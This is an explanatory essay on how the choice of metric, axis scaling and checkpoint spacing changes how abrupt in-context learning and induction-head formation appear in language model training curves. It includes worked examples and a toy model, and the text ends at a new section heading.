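# How the choice of metric changes the apparent abruptness of in-context learning during training

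## In-context learning, induction heads and how training is watched

In-context learning is a language model's ability to use earlier text in its input to predict later text better, without any change to its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns input into output). For example, a model given five English words with their French translations can supply the French for a sixth. A model can also complete an unusual surname correctly because the name appeared a page earlier. This ability develops as the model trains on large amounts of text, without anyone programming it in, and researchers track it by testing copies of the model saved during training.

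How quickly in-context learning seems to emerge during training depends on how it is measured. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested eight saved copies of each of seven Pythia models, a family of open language models of different sizes. They measured the strength of each copy's induction heads, small components that copy repeated text, and the share of questions it answered correctly after ten worked examples. Induction-head strength rose sharply early in training and then flattened, while accuracy began to rise at about the same time but kept climbing gradually to the end. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes how a score built to isolate the benefit of context changes abruptly, while the ordinary training curve shows only a small bump.

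The two curves in each pair describe the same training run, and the model has only one set of weights at each step, so the difference in shape comes from what the researchers chose to measure. The two metrics may measure different things inside the model that develop at different speeds. Or they may measure the same development, which one metric compresses into a short stretch of the graph and the other spreads out.

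### Tokens, predictions and loss

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text. A token is often a whole word together with the space before it, and sometimes a fragment of a word. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) give the example of "Ralph", which is a single token when a space precedes it but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph, where there is no space. The list of possible tokens is fixed before training. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a list of 50,257.

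Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. The correct token is the one that comes next in the training text.

Loss turns the prediction into a number. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token:

loss = −ln(p)

Loss is measured in nats, a unit based on the natural logarithm, and lower is better. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 nats. At a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.0 nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and spreading probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8.

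Because the loss is logarithmic, a tenfold increase in the probability of the correct token lowers it by the same 2.3 nats whether the probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 or from 0.05 to 0.5. Loss can therefore fall a lot while the model's top guess is still nearly always wrong.

The loss on a single token is not very informative, so researchers average the loss over many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues mainly report the loss averaged over all positions in passages of 1,024 tokens, but they also report it for particular positions. The same predictions can yield many different loss curves, depending on which tokens are averaged.

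### Training steps and checkpoints

Training consists of many small steps. At each step, the training program runs the model on a batch of text, computes the loss and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Most of Kaplan and colleagues' training runs lasted 250,000 steps, with 512 passages of 1,024 tokens in each batch. Each step therefore used about half a million tokens, and the full run used 131 billion.

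Some graphs of training put steps on the horizontal axis and others put tokens, and the number of tokens per step varies from run to run. OLMo-2 is an open model family whose developers publish intermediate copies from training. According to *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), 10,000 steps correspond to 21 billion tokens for the version with one billion parameters (weights) and to 42 billion tokens for the version with seven billion.

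Checkpoints are copies of a model's weights saved during training. Researchers mostly study training by running tests on these checkpoints afterwards. They can devise a new metric years after the run ends and still apply it to the checkpoints. Because every metric applied to a checkpoint is computed from the same weights, researchers can compare metrics on a single run.

The drawback of checkpoints is that they don't show what happens between them. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* used six checkpoints of the smaller OLMo-2 model. At the earliest, taken after 21 billion tokens, the model could already copy a label that had appeared earlier in the prompt, so the six checkpoints cannot show whether this skill emerged suddenly or built up over thousands of steps.

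### Two conceptions of in-context learning

Researchers use "in-context learning" to mean two different things. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes them before choosing one.

The better-known conception of in-context learning comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. In this sense, the term means performing a named task, such as translation or arithmetic, using information in the prompt. A few-shot prompt has several solved examples (typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3) followed by one unsolved case. A one-shot prompt has a single example, and a zero-shot prompt has only an instruction. The model's weights don't change in any of these cases.

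In-context learning is usually measured by accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several, so several examples raised its accuracy by about seven percentage points. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model given such examples learns something new or recognises a pattern it met in training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, observes that practitioners often use the term "in-context learning" more narrowly, for cases where the model seems to learn a new task from the prompt.

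The other conception, which Olsson and colleagues trace to Kaplan and colleagues, uses ordinary text rather than tasks. Researchers record the loss at each token position, average it over many documents, and measure how much lower it is late in a passage than early in it. A model that uses context well should predict the 500th token better than the 50th, because it has more preceding text to use. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls roughly as a power law in the position, meaning that each doubling of the distance from the start cuts the loss by about the same proportion.

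Part of this decline belongs to the text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) works from a standard result of information theory: for an ideal predictor, uncertainty about the next token can never increase, on average, as the available context grows. In symbols, if H_n is the uncertainty that remains after seeing n previous tokens, then

H_(n+1) ≤ H_n

The paper also defines a "differential loss", the loss with n tokens of context minus the loss with n − 1, which measures the effect of one more token. How the loss declines with position depends on the kind of data. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) found a similar trend, with a constant added, for language and for the frames of a video, but not for images. In images, the loss is largest at the first pixels and near the centre.

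An ideal predictor only sets the limit, and a real model has to learn to use its context. When Kaplan and colleagues plotted the loss at different positions against training steps, they saw the model pick up short-range information first and longer-range patterns later. A natural way to track in-context learning under the second conception is therefore to compute the gap in loss between early and late positions at each checkpoint.

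Olsson and colleagues adopted the loss gap because it covers the model's general use of context and does not depend on a particular choice of tasks. They acknowledged that it fails to isolate specific behaviours. They also assumed that general loss correlates, on average, with performance on tasks. Yin and Steinhardt reserve the term "in-context learning" for few-shot learning and call the loss gap "token-loss difference". In their experiments, disabling certain components of a trained model harmed few-shot accuracy much more than the loss gap, and disabling others tended to do the reverse.

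Few-shot accuracy measures how well the model does a task, while the loss gap is based on how well it predicts ordinary text. The two are also scored differently, since accuracy counts each answer as right or wrong and loss moves with every change in probability. If one curve jumps and the other climbs gradually, the comparison alone doesn't show which of these differences is responsible.

### The induction circuit

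The mechanism at the centre of the debate is in the attention heads of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. A transformer processes its input in layers, and each layer adds to a running record for each token. Attention heads move information between these records. For each token, a head distributes its attention over that token and the ones before it, then copies information from the records of the tokens it attends to. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends and what it copies are separate matters. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and heads in later layers can use the information that earlier heads have added.

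Two such heads, in different layers, can together continue a repeated pattern. Suppose some token A was followed by B earlier in the text, and A has just appeared again:

[A][B] … [A] → [B]

The first head is a previous-token head. At every position it stores the token that came immediately before, so the record for B includes the information "preceded by A". Quanta Magazine (2022) compares this to annotating each word with the word before it. The second head, the induction head, attends from the new A to the position marked "preceded by A". It copies B from that position, which raises the probability that the model predicts B next.

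The circuit needs two layers because of this annotation. A head in the first layer can compare only the tokens themselves, and B alone does not indicate that A came before it. Elhage and colleagues found that models with a single attention layer and no other processing layers do copy, but crudely. A head in these models attends to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, based on which words tend to follow which in general. An induction head does not depend on such statistics, so it works for any A and B, even in sequences of random tokens. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by this behaviour on repeated random tokens.

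They illustrate the effect with the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, where the phrase "The Dursleys" occurs several times. The model processes it as four tokens, the last of which is "leys". The first time the name appears, the model has little basis for predicting that ending. When the phrase recurs and the model reaches "urs", the circuit can look up what followed "urs" before and make "leys" more likely. The paragraph also contains the singular "Dursley", which ends in a different token, so matching on "urs" alone doesn't determine which ending to predict. Matching on several recent tokens, including "The", helps to distinguish them. Olsson and colleagues' definition allows for this because the match can cover the current token, recent ones or both.

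The same circuit can also make predictions worse. In that paragraph, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" first appears. A model with working induction heads predicts "Dursley" again, so its loss on "Potter" is higher than it was before the heads formed. Averaged over a large body of text, the gains outweigh such errors because names and phrases recur far more often than they switch.

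Olsson and colleagues suggest that copying a surname and translating a sentence are related. To copy, an induction head finds an earlier A followed by B, and predicts B when A appears again. In a looser version of this rule, A and B need only resemble their earlier counterparts. If A is an English word and its counterpart is the French equivalent, completing the pattern amounts to translation. They show a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that behaves this way as well as copying literally. They also hypothesize that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, but they call the evidence for this "preliminary and indirect", strong for small attention-only models and mainly correlational for large ones. Yin and Steinhardt argue that few-shot performance depends chiefly on a different group of heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. The emergence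 of induction heads may therefore not be the same event as the emergence of few-shot ability, even if the two begin together.

Induction heads became prominent because of their timing. Olsson and colleagues reported that, in transformers with more than one layer, the heads form suddenly in a short period early in training, and that most of the benefit from context, as they measured it, appears in the same period. They called this period the "phase change". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined emergent abilities as those absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and there is a separate debate about whether such jumps come from the metric. The curves in that debate mostly compare different trained models, whereas a training curve follows one model over time, so an argument that holds for the first kind of curve has to be tested again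 on the second.

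## What makes a training curve abrupt

Writers on emergence call a curve "abrupt" for three reasons. The curve may be discontinuous, jumping from one value to another with nothing in between. It may change mostly within a short part of the run. Or it may change in a way that would not be expected from its earlier points.

A training curve can't show whether a change is discontinuous. A metric has at most one value per training step, so a continuous line can always pass through the points. Some metrics jump between neighbouring steps, for example when a model gets a question wrong at one step and right at the next, but the scoring rule would produce that jump even if the weights had barely changed. In physics, a phase transition is strictly discontinuous only in an infinitely large system. Zhao (2026) applies the same standard to neural networks in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Under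 this standard, a steep curve alone is not a phase transition, which becomes sharp only in a limit. No training run reaches such a limit. Olsson and colleagues call the phase change "discontinuous" in one place, but their definition requires only an abrupt change that alters the model's behaviour, and they compare it to melting ice.

The dispute is therefore about short transitions and unexpected ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) calls these properties sharpness and unpredictability, and defines an emergent ability as one that has both.

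A change can be sharp and still predictable. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) took models too weak to show an ability and fine-tuned them, which means giving them extra training on the task. Fine-tuned models make the jump at a smaller scale than untuned ones. The researchers could use this shift to predict where untuned models would jump, working from models trained with as little as a quarter of the compute.

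The phase change is predictable in a similar way. Olsson and colleagues saw it at about the same point in models of very different sizes, so its timing in one run can be used to predict roughly when it will occur in the next. The timing may be similar partly because they trained the models on the same text in the same order. Someone who had seen only the first billion tokens of a single run would have had much less evidence for predicting it.

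Whether anyone can predict which metric will jump also matters. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, pointed out in Quanta Magazine that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's paper doesn't explain this, and concluded that "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable."

Sometimes the early points look uninformative only because the test is too small. As Schaeffer and colleagues note, a test can't detect differences in accuracy smaller than one divided by the number of items. A model that correctly answers 0.4% of a type of question will score zero on a 100-question test about two times in three. Its accuracy could double and the curve might still look flat.

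### Transition width

A simple measure of abruptness is the transition width, which is the training time a metric takes to go from 10% to 90% of its total change. If a score starts at 0.10 and ends at 0.60, the total change is 0.50, and the width is the time it takes to get from 0.15 to 0.55. Leaving out the first and last tenth of the change keeps slow drift at either end from dominating the result.

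The width of a change can be a number of steps, a number of tokens or a share of the run, and the choice can greatly affect how abrupt the change looks. In their small models, Olsson and colleagues place the phase change at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens, in runs of about 10 billion, so it takes up about a fifth of the run. Across all their models they give a window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which for large models comes perhaps 1–2% of the way through training. The change takes a similar number of tokens in both cases, but it looks far more sudden in the large models, mainly because their training continued for much longer afterwards.

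The width also depends on the metric's final value. For example, a score might rise from 0 to 0.4 between steps 800 and 1,200, then rise slowly to 0.8 by step 143,000, the length of the Pythia runs. It would reach 10% of its total change at step 880 and 90% at about step 114,600, so its width would be nearly 114,000 steps. If training had stopped at step 1,200, the width would have been 320 steps. A metric that jumps and then keeps improving can therefore count as gradual, so a reader needs to see the curve as well as the width.

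Fitting a smooth curve to all the points is less sensitive to noise than reading off two crossings. *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (2025) trained recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, to do addition, and fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to each network's test accuracy. It recorded the level at which each curve flattened and a critical point that locates the rise. The fits were good, with an average R² (the share of the variation that the curve accounts for) of 0.84 for one type of network and 0.92 for the other.

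A sigmoid also gives a width. If the curve has the form

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − c)/s))

where t is time, c is the midpoint and s sets the steepness, then the 10–90% width is 2 ln 9 × s, or about 4.4s. But a sigmoid is symmetrical, so it fits badly when a fast rise gives way to a long slow climb.

### The emergence score

Schaeffer and colleagues used a different measure, the emergence score. They took it from earlier work on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. For a series of values y in order of model size,

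emergence score = ± (highest y − lowest y) / √(median of (y_i − y_(i−1))²)

The sign is positive if the highest value comes after the lowest and negative if it comes before. The denominator is the typical difference between consecutive values. Because it uses a median, a single huge difference barely affects it, so the score is high when the total change is much larger than the typical difference.

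Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the example of four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The emergence score is the range of these scores divided by the square root of the median squared difference between successive scores. The differences are 5, 10 and 70, and their squares are 25, 100 and 4,900. The range is 85 and the median square is 100, so the emergence score is 85/√100 = 8.5.

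According to a survey by Berti and colleagues, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo counted a result as emergent only if it scored above 100. Berti and colleagues call this threshold stringent and suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might also qualify. The example scores well below 20, though most people would call its rise from 20% to 90% between neighbouring models a jump.

One reason is that the score depends on how many points the curve has. Suppose someone tests three more models, midway between the original four, and each scores exactly midway between its neighbours:

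5, 7.5, 10, 15, 20, 55, 90

The curve looks the same as before when its points are joined by straight lines, but the typical difference is now 5 instead of 10, so the score doubles to 17. A straight line has the same problem. With N evenly spaced values, every difference is the same and the range is N − 1 times that difference, so the score is N − 1. Four points on a straight line score 3, and 200 points score 199, which is above the threshold of 100 even though the line has no jump.

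A threshold chosen for model sizes therefore can't carry over to training, where a curve may have hundreds of points. Training curves also often have long flat stretches. If most successive differences fall on these stretches, the median measures only the noise between neighbouring checkpoints. Testing each checkpoint on more text would then raise the score by reducing that noise. The score also ignores the horizontal distance between points, so the series 5, 10, 20, 90 scores 8.5 whether the last gap is 50 steps or 50,000. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the score only suggests emergence, and they checked it against hand-labelled examples. Transition width is the better measure for a training run, provided it is reported with the checkpoint spacing.

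### Rescaling the vertical axis

Both measures depend on the scale of the vertical axis. For instance, taking logarithms of the values 5, 10, 20 and 90 lowers their emergence score from 8.5 to 4.2.

Any curve that rises throughout a run is straight on some scale. Each value of the metric occurs at exactly one time, so replacing every value with the time it occurred produces a straight line. That scale is artificial, but ordinary ones can have the same effect. The sigmoid above becomes a straight line if the vertical axis shows log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)), instead of y. Probabilities of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 become −4.6, −2.2, 0, 2.2 and 4.6, which are almost evenly spaced. Scoring everything above 0.5 as 1 and everything else as 0 instead turns the same curve into a single jump.

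A stretch where the metric is constant stays flat however the metric is rescaled, and a rescaling that preserves order can't remove a dip. A rescaling that straightens one run's curve may bend another's. Within a single run, any two metrics that both rise throughout are rescalings of each other, so finding a formula afterwards that converts one into the other is little evidence that they measure the same development. One fixed formula that connects them across many runs and tasks is better evidence.

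Schaeffer and colleagues plotted GPT-3's arithmetic accuracy on a logarithmic axis and described the improvement with model size as smooth. Berti and colleagues object that such an axis can create an "illusion of smoothness", because accuracy on the longer answers still jumps from under 10% to nearly 100% at the largest size. On a logarithmic axis, that rise takes up no more room than a rise from 0.1% to 1%. The logarithmic plot is good evidence that accuracy was already improving among the smaller models, which matters for whether the improvement was predictable, but most of the gain in correct answers still came at the largest size.

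Different considerations favour different scales. One advantage of loss is that the loss of a passage is the sum of the losses of its tokens, because the probability of the passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

Schaeffer and colleagues call a metric linear or nonlinear according to how it relates to the per-token error rate. The number of wrong tokens in an answer is approximately linear by this definition. But the probability of the correct token is e^(−loss), with loss in nats, so a metric that is linear in the error rate is nonlinear in the loss. Whether a metric counts as linear therefore depends on which of the two is the baseline.

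Another reason to prefer a scale is that it matches what people want from the model. Berti and colleagues consider the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. The answer 2724 has only one wrong digit, so it scores as nearly right on a metric that counts the edits needed to correct it, even though it is off by 7,000. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues more generally that the debate concerns what a metric means for mastery of the task as well as the metric's mathematical form.

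Smooth metrics can also improve when the model has learned nothing useful about the answers. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) discusses the Brier score, which sums the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so lower is better. With four options, a model that has no information about the answer does best by giving each option 25%, for a score of 0.75. If it gave 100% to an option chosen at random, it would average 1.5. A model could gradually shift from confident random guesses to even probabilities, halving its Brier score, without getting any better at choosing the right answer.

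A scale may also correspond to something inside the model. A transformer computes a raw score called a logit for each token, then converts these scores into probabilities. Its attention heads contribute to the logits roughly by addition. If an induction head grew steadily stronger and nothing else changed, the logit of the token it copies would rise steadily, while the token's probability would follow an S-shaped curve. Berti and colleagues regard an ability as most convincingly emergent when a simple internal mechanism explains it, and they consider an abrupt curve neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence.

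The right metric depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model's sums should look at how often they are completely correct, however suddenly that rate rises. Loss or logits are more informative about whether learning itself sped up.

### Rescaling the horizontal axis

The horizontal axis has a similar effect. A rise from step 800 to step 1,200 in a run of 143,000 steps takes up 400/143,000 of a linear axis, or about 0.3%, and looks like a vertical line. On a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1, it takes up

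ln(1,200/800) / ln(143,000) ≈ 3.4%

which is twelve times as wide. Starting the axis at step 100 instead would widen it to 5.6%.

A logarithmic axis gives equal width to equal ratios of training steps, so a rise from step 80,000 to step 120,000 takes up only 3.4% of the axis. The same rise takes up 28% of a linear axis. Late changes therefore look more sudden on a logarithmic axis, while early ones look more sudden on a linear axis. Because induction heads form early in training, the choice of axis greatly affects how sudden their formation looks.

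Equal numbers of steps don't bring equal amounts of learning, so neither axis is neutral. In Olsson and colleagues' small models, the learning rate, which controls how far the weights shift at each step, increased over the first 1.5 billion tokens, so later steps in that period could move the weights further than earlier ones. The period overlaps with the start of the phase change. The number of tokens per step can also vary within a run, as it did in their two largest models, and the shape of the curve then depends on whether it is plotted against steps or tokens.

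Some researchers plot training curves against a measure of progress instead of training time. One study of how models learn syntax used the distance the weights had moved. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* uses the model's loss on its training text, and reports that performance on some tasks improves markedly once the loss falls below a threshold. An improvement that looks abrupt when plotted against loss can still be gradual in time, because loss falls quickly at the beginning of training and slowly later. Late in a run, a model may need many thousands of steps to cross a narrow range of loss.

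### Checkpoint spacing

The gap between checkpoints limits how sharp a measured transition can be. Suppose a metric's entire change happens between two neighbouring checkpoints, and the graph joins them with a straight line. The transition's width, measured from 10% to 90% of the change, is then 0.8 times the gap, whether the real change took one training step or every step between the checkpoints.

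Olsson and colleagues trained their small models, which have one to six layers, for 10,000 steps and saved a snapshot every 50 steps, 200 in all. Each step used about a million tokens, so about 40 snapshots fall between 1 and 3 billion tokens, enough to trace the shape of the change in some detail.

Their full-scale models have between 13 million and 13 billion parameters. For each of these they used 15 snapshots, or 14 for the largest, taken at powers of two from step 32 to step 131,072, plus one or two at the end. They say that having so few snapshots makes the shape of the curves harder to judge than for the small models.

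The reported window, 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, spans a single doubling of the token count. The snapshot at step 2,048 comes just before the window, at 2.15 billion tokens. For the four smaller full-scale models, the next two snapshots are at about 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls inside the window. The two largest models used more tokens per step after step 2,048, so their next snapshot comes later than 4.3 billion tokens, possibly after the window ends.

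These snapshots can show that a metric was low at 2.15 billion tokens and high at 8.6 billion, but not whether it rose steadily or all at once in between. The evidence for the shape of the transition comes mainly from the small models. The gaps are easy to miss on a logarithmic axis, where snapshots at powers of two appear evenly spaced even though the last gap before step 131,072 covers half of the steps up to that point. Yin and Steinhardt's comparison has a similar weakness because it uses only eight checkpoints for each Pythia model.

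Even checkpoints 50 steps apart can be too widely spaced to measure how fast a change happens. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) follows a geometric change in small networks that takes about 200,000 steps under the standard settings. Under other settings it took no more than 350 steps, and most of it fell between two consecutive checkpoints. The paper predicted how fast the change should proceed, but the fitted slopes ranged from 0.39 to 1.42 between runs, and it concluded that the change was too fast to measure a rate at that spacing.

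Sparse data points are a bigger problem in the debate about model size than in the study of training curves. Schaeffer and colleagues list having too few large models as one cause of apparent jumps, and the GPT-3 family they tested had only four sizes. The largest model has 175 billion parameters, 26 times as many as the next largest, which has 6.7 billion. Filling that gap would require training new models from scratch, whereas researchers who doubt the shape of an early training curve can repeat the first few thousand steps and save checkpoints more often.

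## Loss, a continuous metric that can still drop suddenly

Loss changes quickly when the model's probabilities change quickly. It is a continuous metric, with no threshold at which a slightly better prediction starts to count as correct, but that doesn't guarantee a smooth curve.

### A skill with two parts

A toy model, offered here only as an illustration, shows how ordinary training can produce a long wait followed by a fast change. Suppose a skill depends on two parts, u and v, and its strength s is their product:

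s = uv

The skill is absent when s is 0 and complete when s is 1. Neither part is any use without the other, much as an induction head needs a previous-token head. The loss is

loss = (1 − s)²/2

Training changes u and v in the direction that lowers the loss. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, the two parts change at these rates:

du/dt = v(1 − s)  and  dv/dt = u(1 − s)

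The speed of each part depends on the size of the other. While both are tiny, both barely move, even though the loss is near its highest. As they grow they speed each other up, until the skill is almost complete and there is little error left to correct. If u and v start equal they stay equal, and the strength of the skill follows

ds/dt = 2s(1 − s)

The solution is a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve described earlier. The starting strength determines how long the flat part lasts:

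| Starting strength | Time to reach 0.1 | Time to reach 0.5 | Time to reach 0.9 | 10–90% width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 | 2.2 |
| 0.000001 | 5.81 | 6.91 | 8.01 | 2.2 |

Time is in arbitrary units. The rise takes equally long in both rows, but it takes up 48% of the time needed to reach 0.9 in the first row and 27% in the second. A smaller starting value therefore makes the same rise look more sudden on a graph of the whole run. The loss falls a little faster than the skill rises, with a width of about 1.8.

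The strength of a skill with only one part instead follows ds/dt = 1 − s, so it grows fastest at the start and then slows down. If it starts at zero, its 10–90% width is also 2.2, and its top speed is twice that of the two-part skill. Yet few people would call its curve abrupt, because it has no flat stretch before the rise, a difference that transition width alone does not capture.

The skill is already growing during the flat stretch. Its log-odds rise in a straight line from start to finish, as with any logistic curve, here at 2 per unit of time. Growing from 0.001 to 0.01 takes about a quarter of the time needed to reach 0.9, but lowers the loss only from 0.499 to 0.490. A plot of the log-odds would show steady progress during this period, but to draw it, a researcher would need to know which skill to look for and be able to measure a strength of one thousandth.

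The equations come from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They studied deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but only add and multiply by constants, so any such network can be rewritten with a single layer. Even these networks went through long plateaus and rapid transitions, because training adjusts each layer separately while the output depends on the product of the layers. The time a network took to learn a relationship between inputs and outputs was inversely proportional to the strength of that relationship in the data.

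The exact solution by Saxe and colleagues assumes special initial weights that keep the different relationships from interfering with each other. It was still a reasonable approximation when they simulated linear networks starting from small random weights. It also came close for a nonlinear network on the same task, though they warned that this probably depends on the problem.

The plateau requires both parts to start small. If u starts at 1 and v at 0, v begins to grow immediately and the curve has no flat stretch. In a similar experiment, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each attention head could match against a blend of a token and the one before it, which meant the model didn't need a separate previous-token head. In-context learning then appeared in one-layer models, where it otherwise never substantially develops, and it appeared earlier in deeper ones. A real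 transformer has far more than two parts, so the toy model explains the direction of this result but not its size.

### The bump in the average loss

The training curves of real language models are mostly convex, meaning that the loss falls more and more slowly. A plateau followed by a drop is not convex, because the fall speeds up. In the toy model, it keeps speeding up until s reaches one third, and after that the curve is convex.

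Olsson and colleagues found a small bump in the training curves of models with more than one layer. The bump occurs during the phase change, and the loss falls more steeply there than just before or after. They describe it as the only place where the curve is not convex. One-layer models have no bump. At least among the small models, the deeper models' loss first separates from the one-layer model's loss at the bump.

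Convexity is a useful test because stretching or squeezing an axis evenly doesn't affect it, though switching to a logarithmic time axis does. Exponential decay is convex at every moment, but on a logarithmic time axis it appears to stay flat and then plunge. The bump is informative when loss is plotted against training time on a linear axis.

The bump is modest, but it appears in an average over many thousands of tokens, where most skills would leave no visible trace. Olsson and colleagues write that the emergence of arithmetic, for example, would be "microscopic on the loss curve". They take the bump as a sign that the phase change affects predictions across a wide range of text.

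### What an average can hide

The training curve averages a huge number of curves, one for each token. To break down the bump by token, Olsson and colleagues plotted the loss on individual tokens over training, using the Harry Potter paragraph described earlier. During the phase change, the loss on the last token of "The Dursleys" drops sharply, while the loss on the first "Mrs Potter" rises. They chose the passage by hand and present it as an anecdote.

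Changes in opposite directions cancel in the average loss. If the loss falls by 1 nat on 30 of 1,000 tokens and rises by 1 nat on 10 others, the average falls by 0.02 nats, although the model's predictions have changed substantially on 40 tokens.

Averaging the loss over all tokens can also hide a sudden gain in a rare skill. If a skill matters for one token in 1,000, and learning it makes the correct token ten times as probable there, the loss on those tokens falls by 2.3 nats each, but the average loss falls by only 0.0023 nats. Even if this happened in a single training step, nobody would notice it on an ordinary loss curve.

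Olsson and colleagues also recorded each snapshot's separate losses on 10,000 tokens, each from a different piece of text. They found the two combinations of these losses that varied most between snapshots, and used them as axes to plot each model's path during training. The path turns abruptly during the phase change in every model except the one with a single layer. The turn means that the model has begun to improve on a different mix of tokens, which the average loss can't show. Researchers can also break down the average loss by comparing positions in a passage, or by masking the tokens that the model could have copied.

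An average can also hide sudden changes that happen at different times. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) studied a mathematically tractable case. Their network receives a string of bits, some of which specify a task and 32 of which are data. The answer is whether three data bits specific to that task contain an odd or even number of 1s. Some tasks are much more common than others, with the k-th most common having a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a constant.

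In their simplified model, each task is a two-part skill like the one above, and it grows along its own logistic curve at a speed proportional to its frequency. With α = 0.6, the second task is about a third as common as the first, so it takes three times as long to learn from the same starting strength. The fifth takes 13 times as long. With a large number of tasks, the S-shaped curves overlap and the total loss follows a smooth power law in the training time T:

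loss ∝ T^(−α/(α+1))

For α = 0.6 the exponent is −0.375, so each doubling of training time cuts the loss by about 23%. A graph of the total loss would not show that the network was learning its tasks one by one.

Nam and colleagues then compared the model with a real two-layer network. They set one constant by training the network on a single task, then used it to predict when each of five tasks would emerge in a network trained on all five. The predictions matched the network's curves well, and an experiment with a transformer gave an equivalent result. This case is unusually simple because each input requires exactly one skill, whereas predicting a word in ordinary text may require several.

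The sum of many gradual curves is also smooth, so a smooth average is not evidence of sudden changes in the individual curves. To find out whether there are any, researchers have to examine those curves separately.

### Searching for hidden breakthroughs

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for sudden changes without deciding in advance which skills to test. They started by tracking each token's loss separately and grouping tokens whose loss curves had similar shapes. Tokens that improve at the same time may depend on the same newly learned skill.

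This grouping can fail when one token depends on several skills, since its loss then combines several changes. Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), therefore divides each token's loss a second time, among directions in weight space. A direction is a fixed combination of changes to the weights, and any step of training is a sum of movements along many directions. Kangaslahti and colleagues used the directions in which the loss curved most sharply at successive checkpoints. Between one checkpoint and the next, the change in a token's loss due to movement along a direction is approximately

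(slope of the token's loss along the direction) × (distance the weights moved along it)

with a correction for curvature. Adding up these changes over the run gives a separate curve for each token and direction. A clustering algorithm then groups the tokens whose curves along a given direction look alike.

The first test of POLCA used a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add pairs of three-digit numbers. Its loss on 5,000 output digits was measured every 20 training steps. Clustering the plain loss curves separated the digits by position fairly well, because the network learns different positions, such as the hundreds and the units, at different times. It didn't separate the digits that require carrying a 1 from the previous column from those that don't. In the plain-loss cluster with the highest share of carries, 51% of the digits involved one, compared with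 97% in a cluster produced by POLCA.

Kangaslahti and colleagues also counted hidden breakthroughs. They called a cluster's breakthrough hidden if its curves' points of greatest acceleration came, on average, after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off. None of the clusters made from plain loss curves had a hidden breakthrough, compared with 35.5% of the POLCA clusters. For an older method that attributes loss changes to individual weights instead of combinations of them, the figure was 1.9%.

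Every curve has a point of greatest acceleration, however gradual it is, so the 35.5% does not by itself show that the changes were abrupt. The criterion does show that the network was still changing after the average had flattened, and when those changes happened. Their abruptness has to be judged from the shape of the plotted curves, several of which show fast movement along a direction while the tokens' full loss stays smooth.

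A second experiment used a three-layer model with 40 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. Excluding directions along which the average loss rose left 26, and 22 of those had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained places where the next word is "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them. Along the same direction, a cluster of similar-looking phrases with other functions, such as items in a list, moved the opposite way. Clusters made from the plain loss curves showed breakthroughs only very early in training.

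These results support the idea that a smooth loss curve can hide faster changes, but each is a change in one component of a token's loss. Movement along other directions can offset such a change or spread it out, so that the probability the model gives the token changes gradually. The choice of directions is also a choice of metric, and Kangaslahti and colleagues regard the best choice as an open question. They set aside tokens whose loss rose along a direction, which removed about half of the tokens in the Wikipedia experiment, and they refined the grammatical labels by hand. The method also needs frequent checkpoints, and they have tried it only on small models.

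### When every token depends on the same skill

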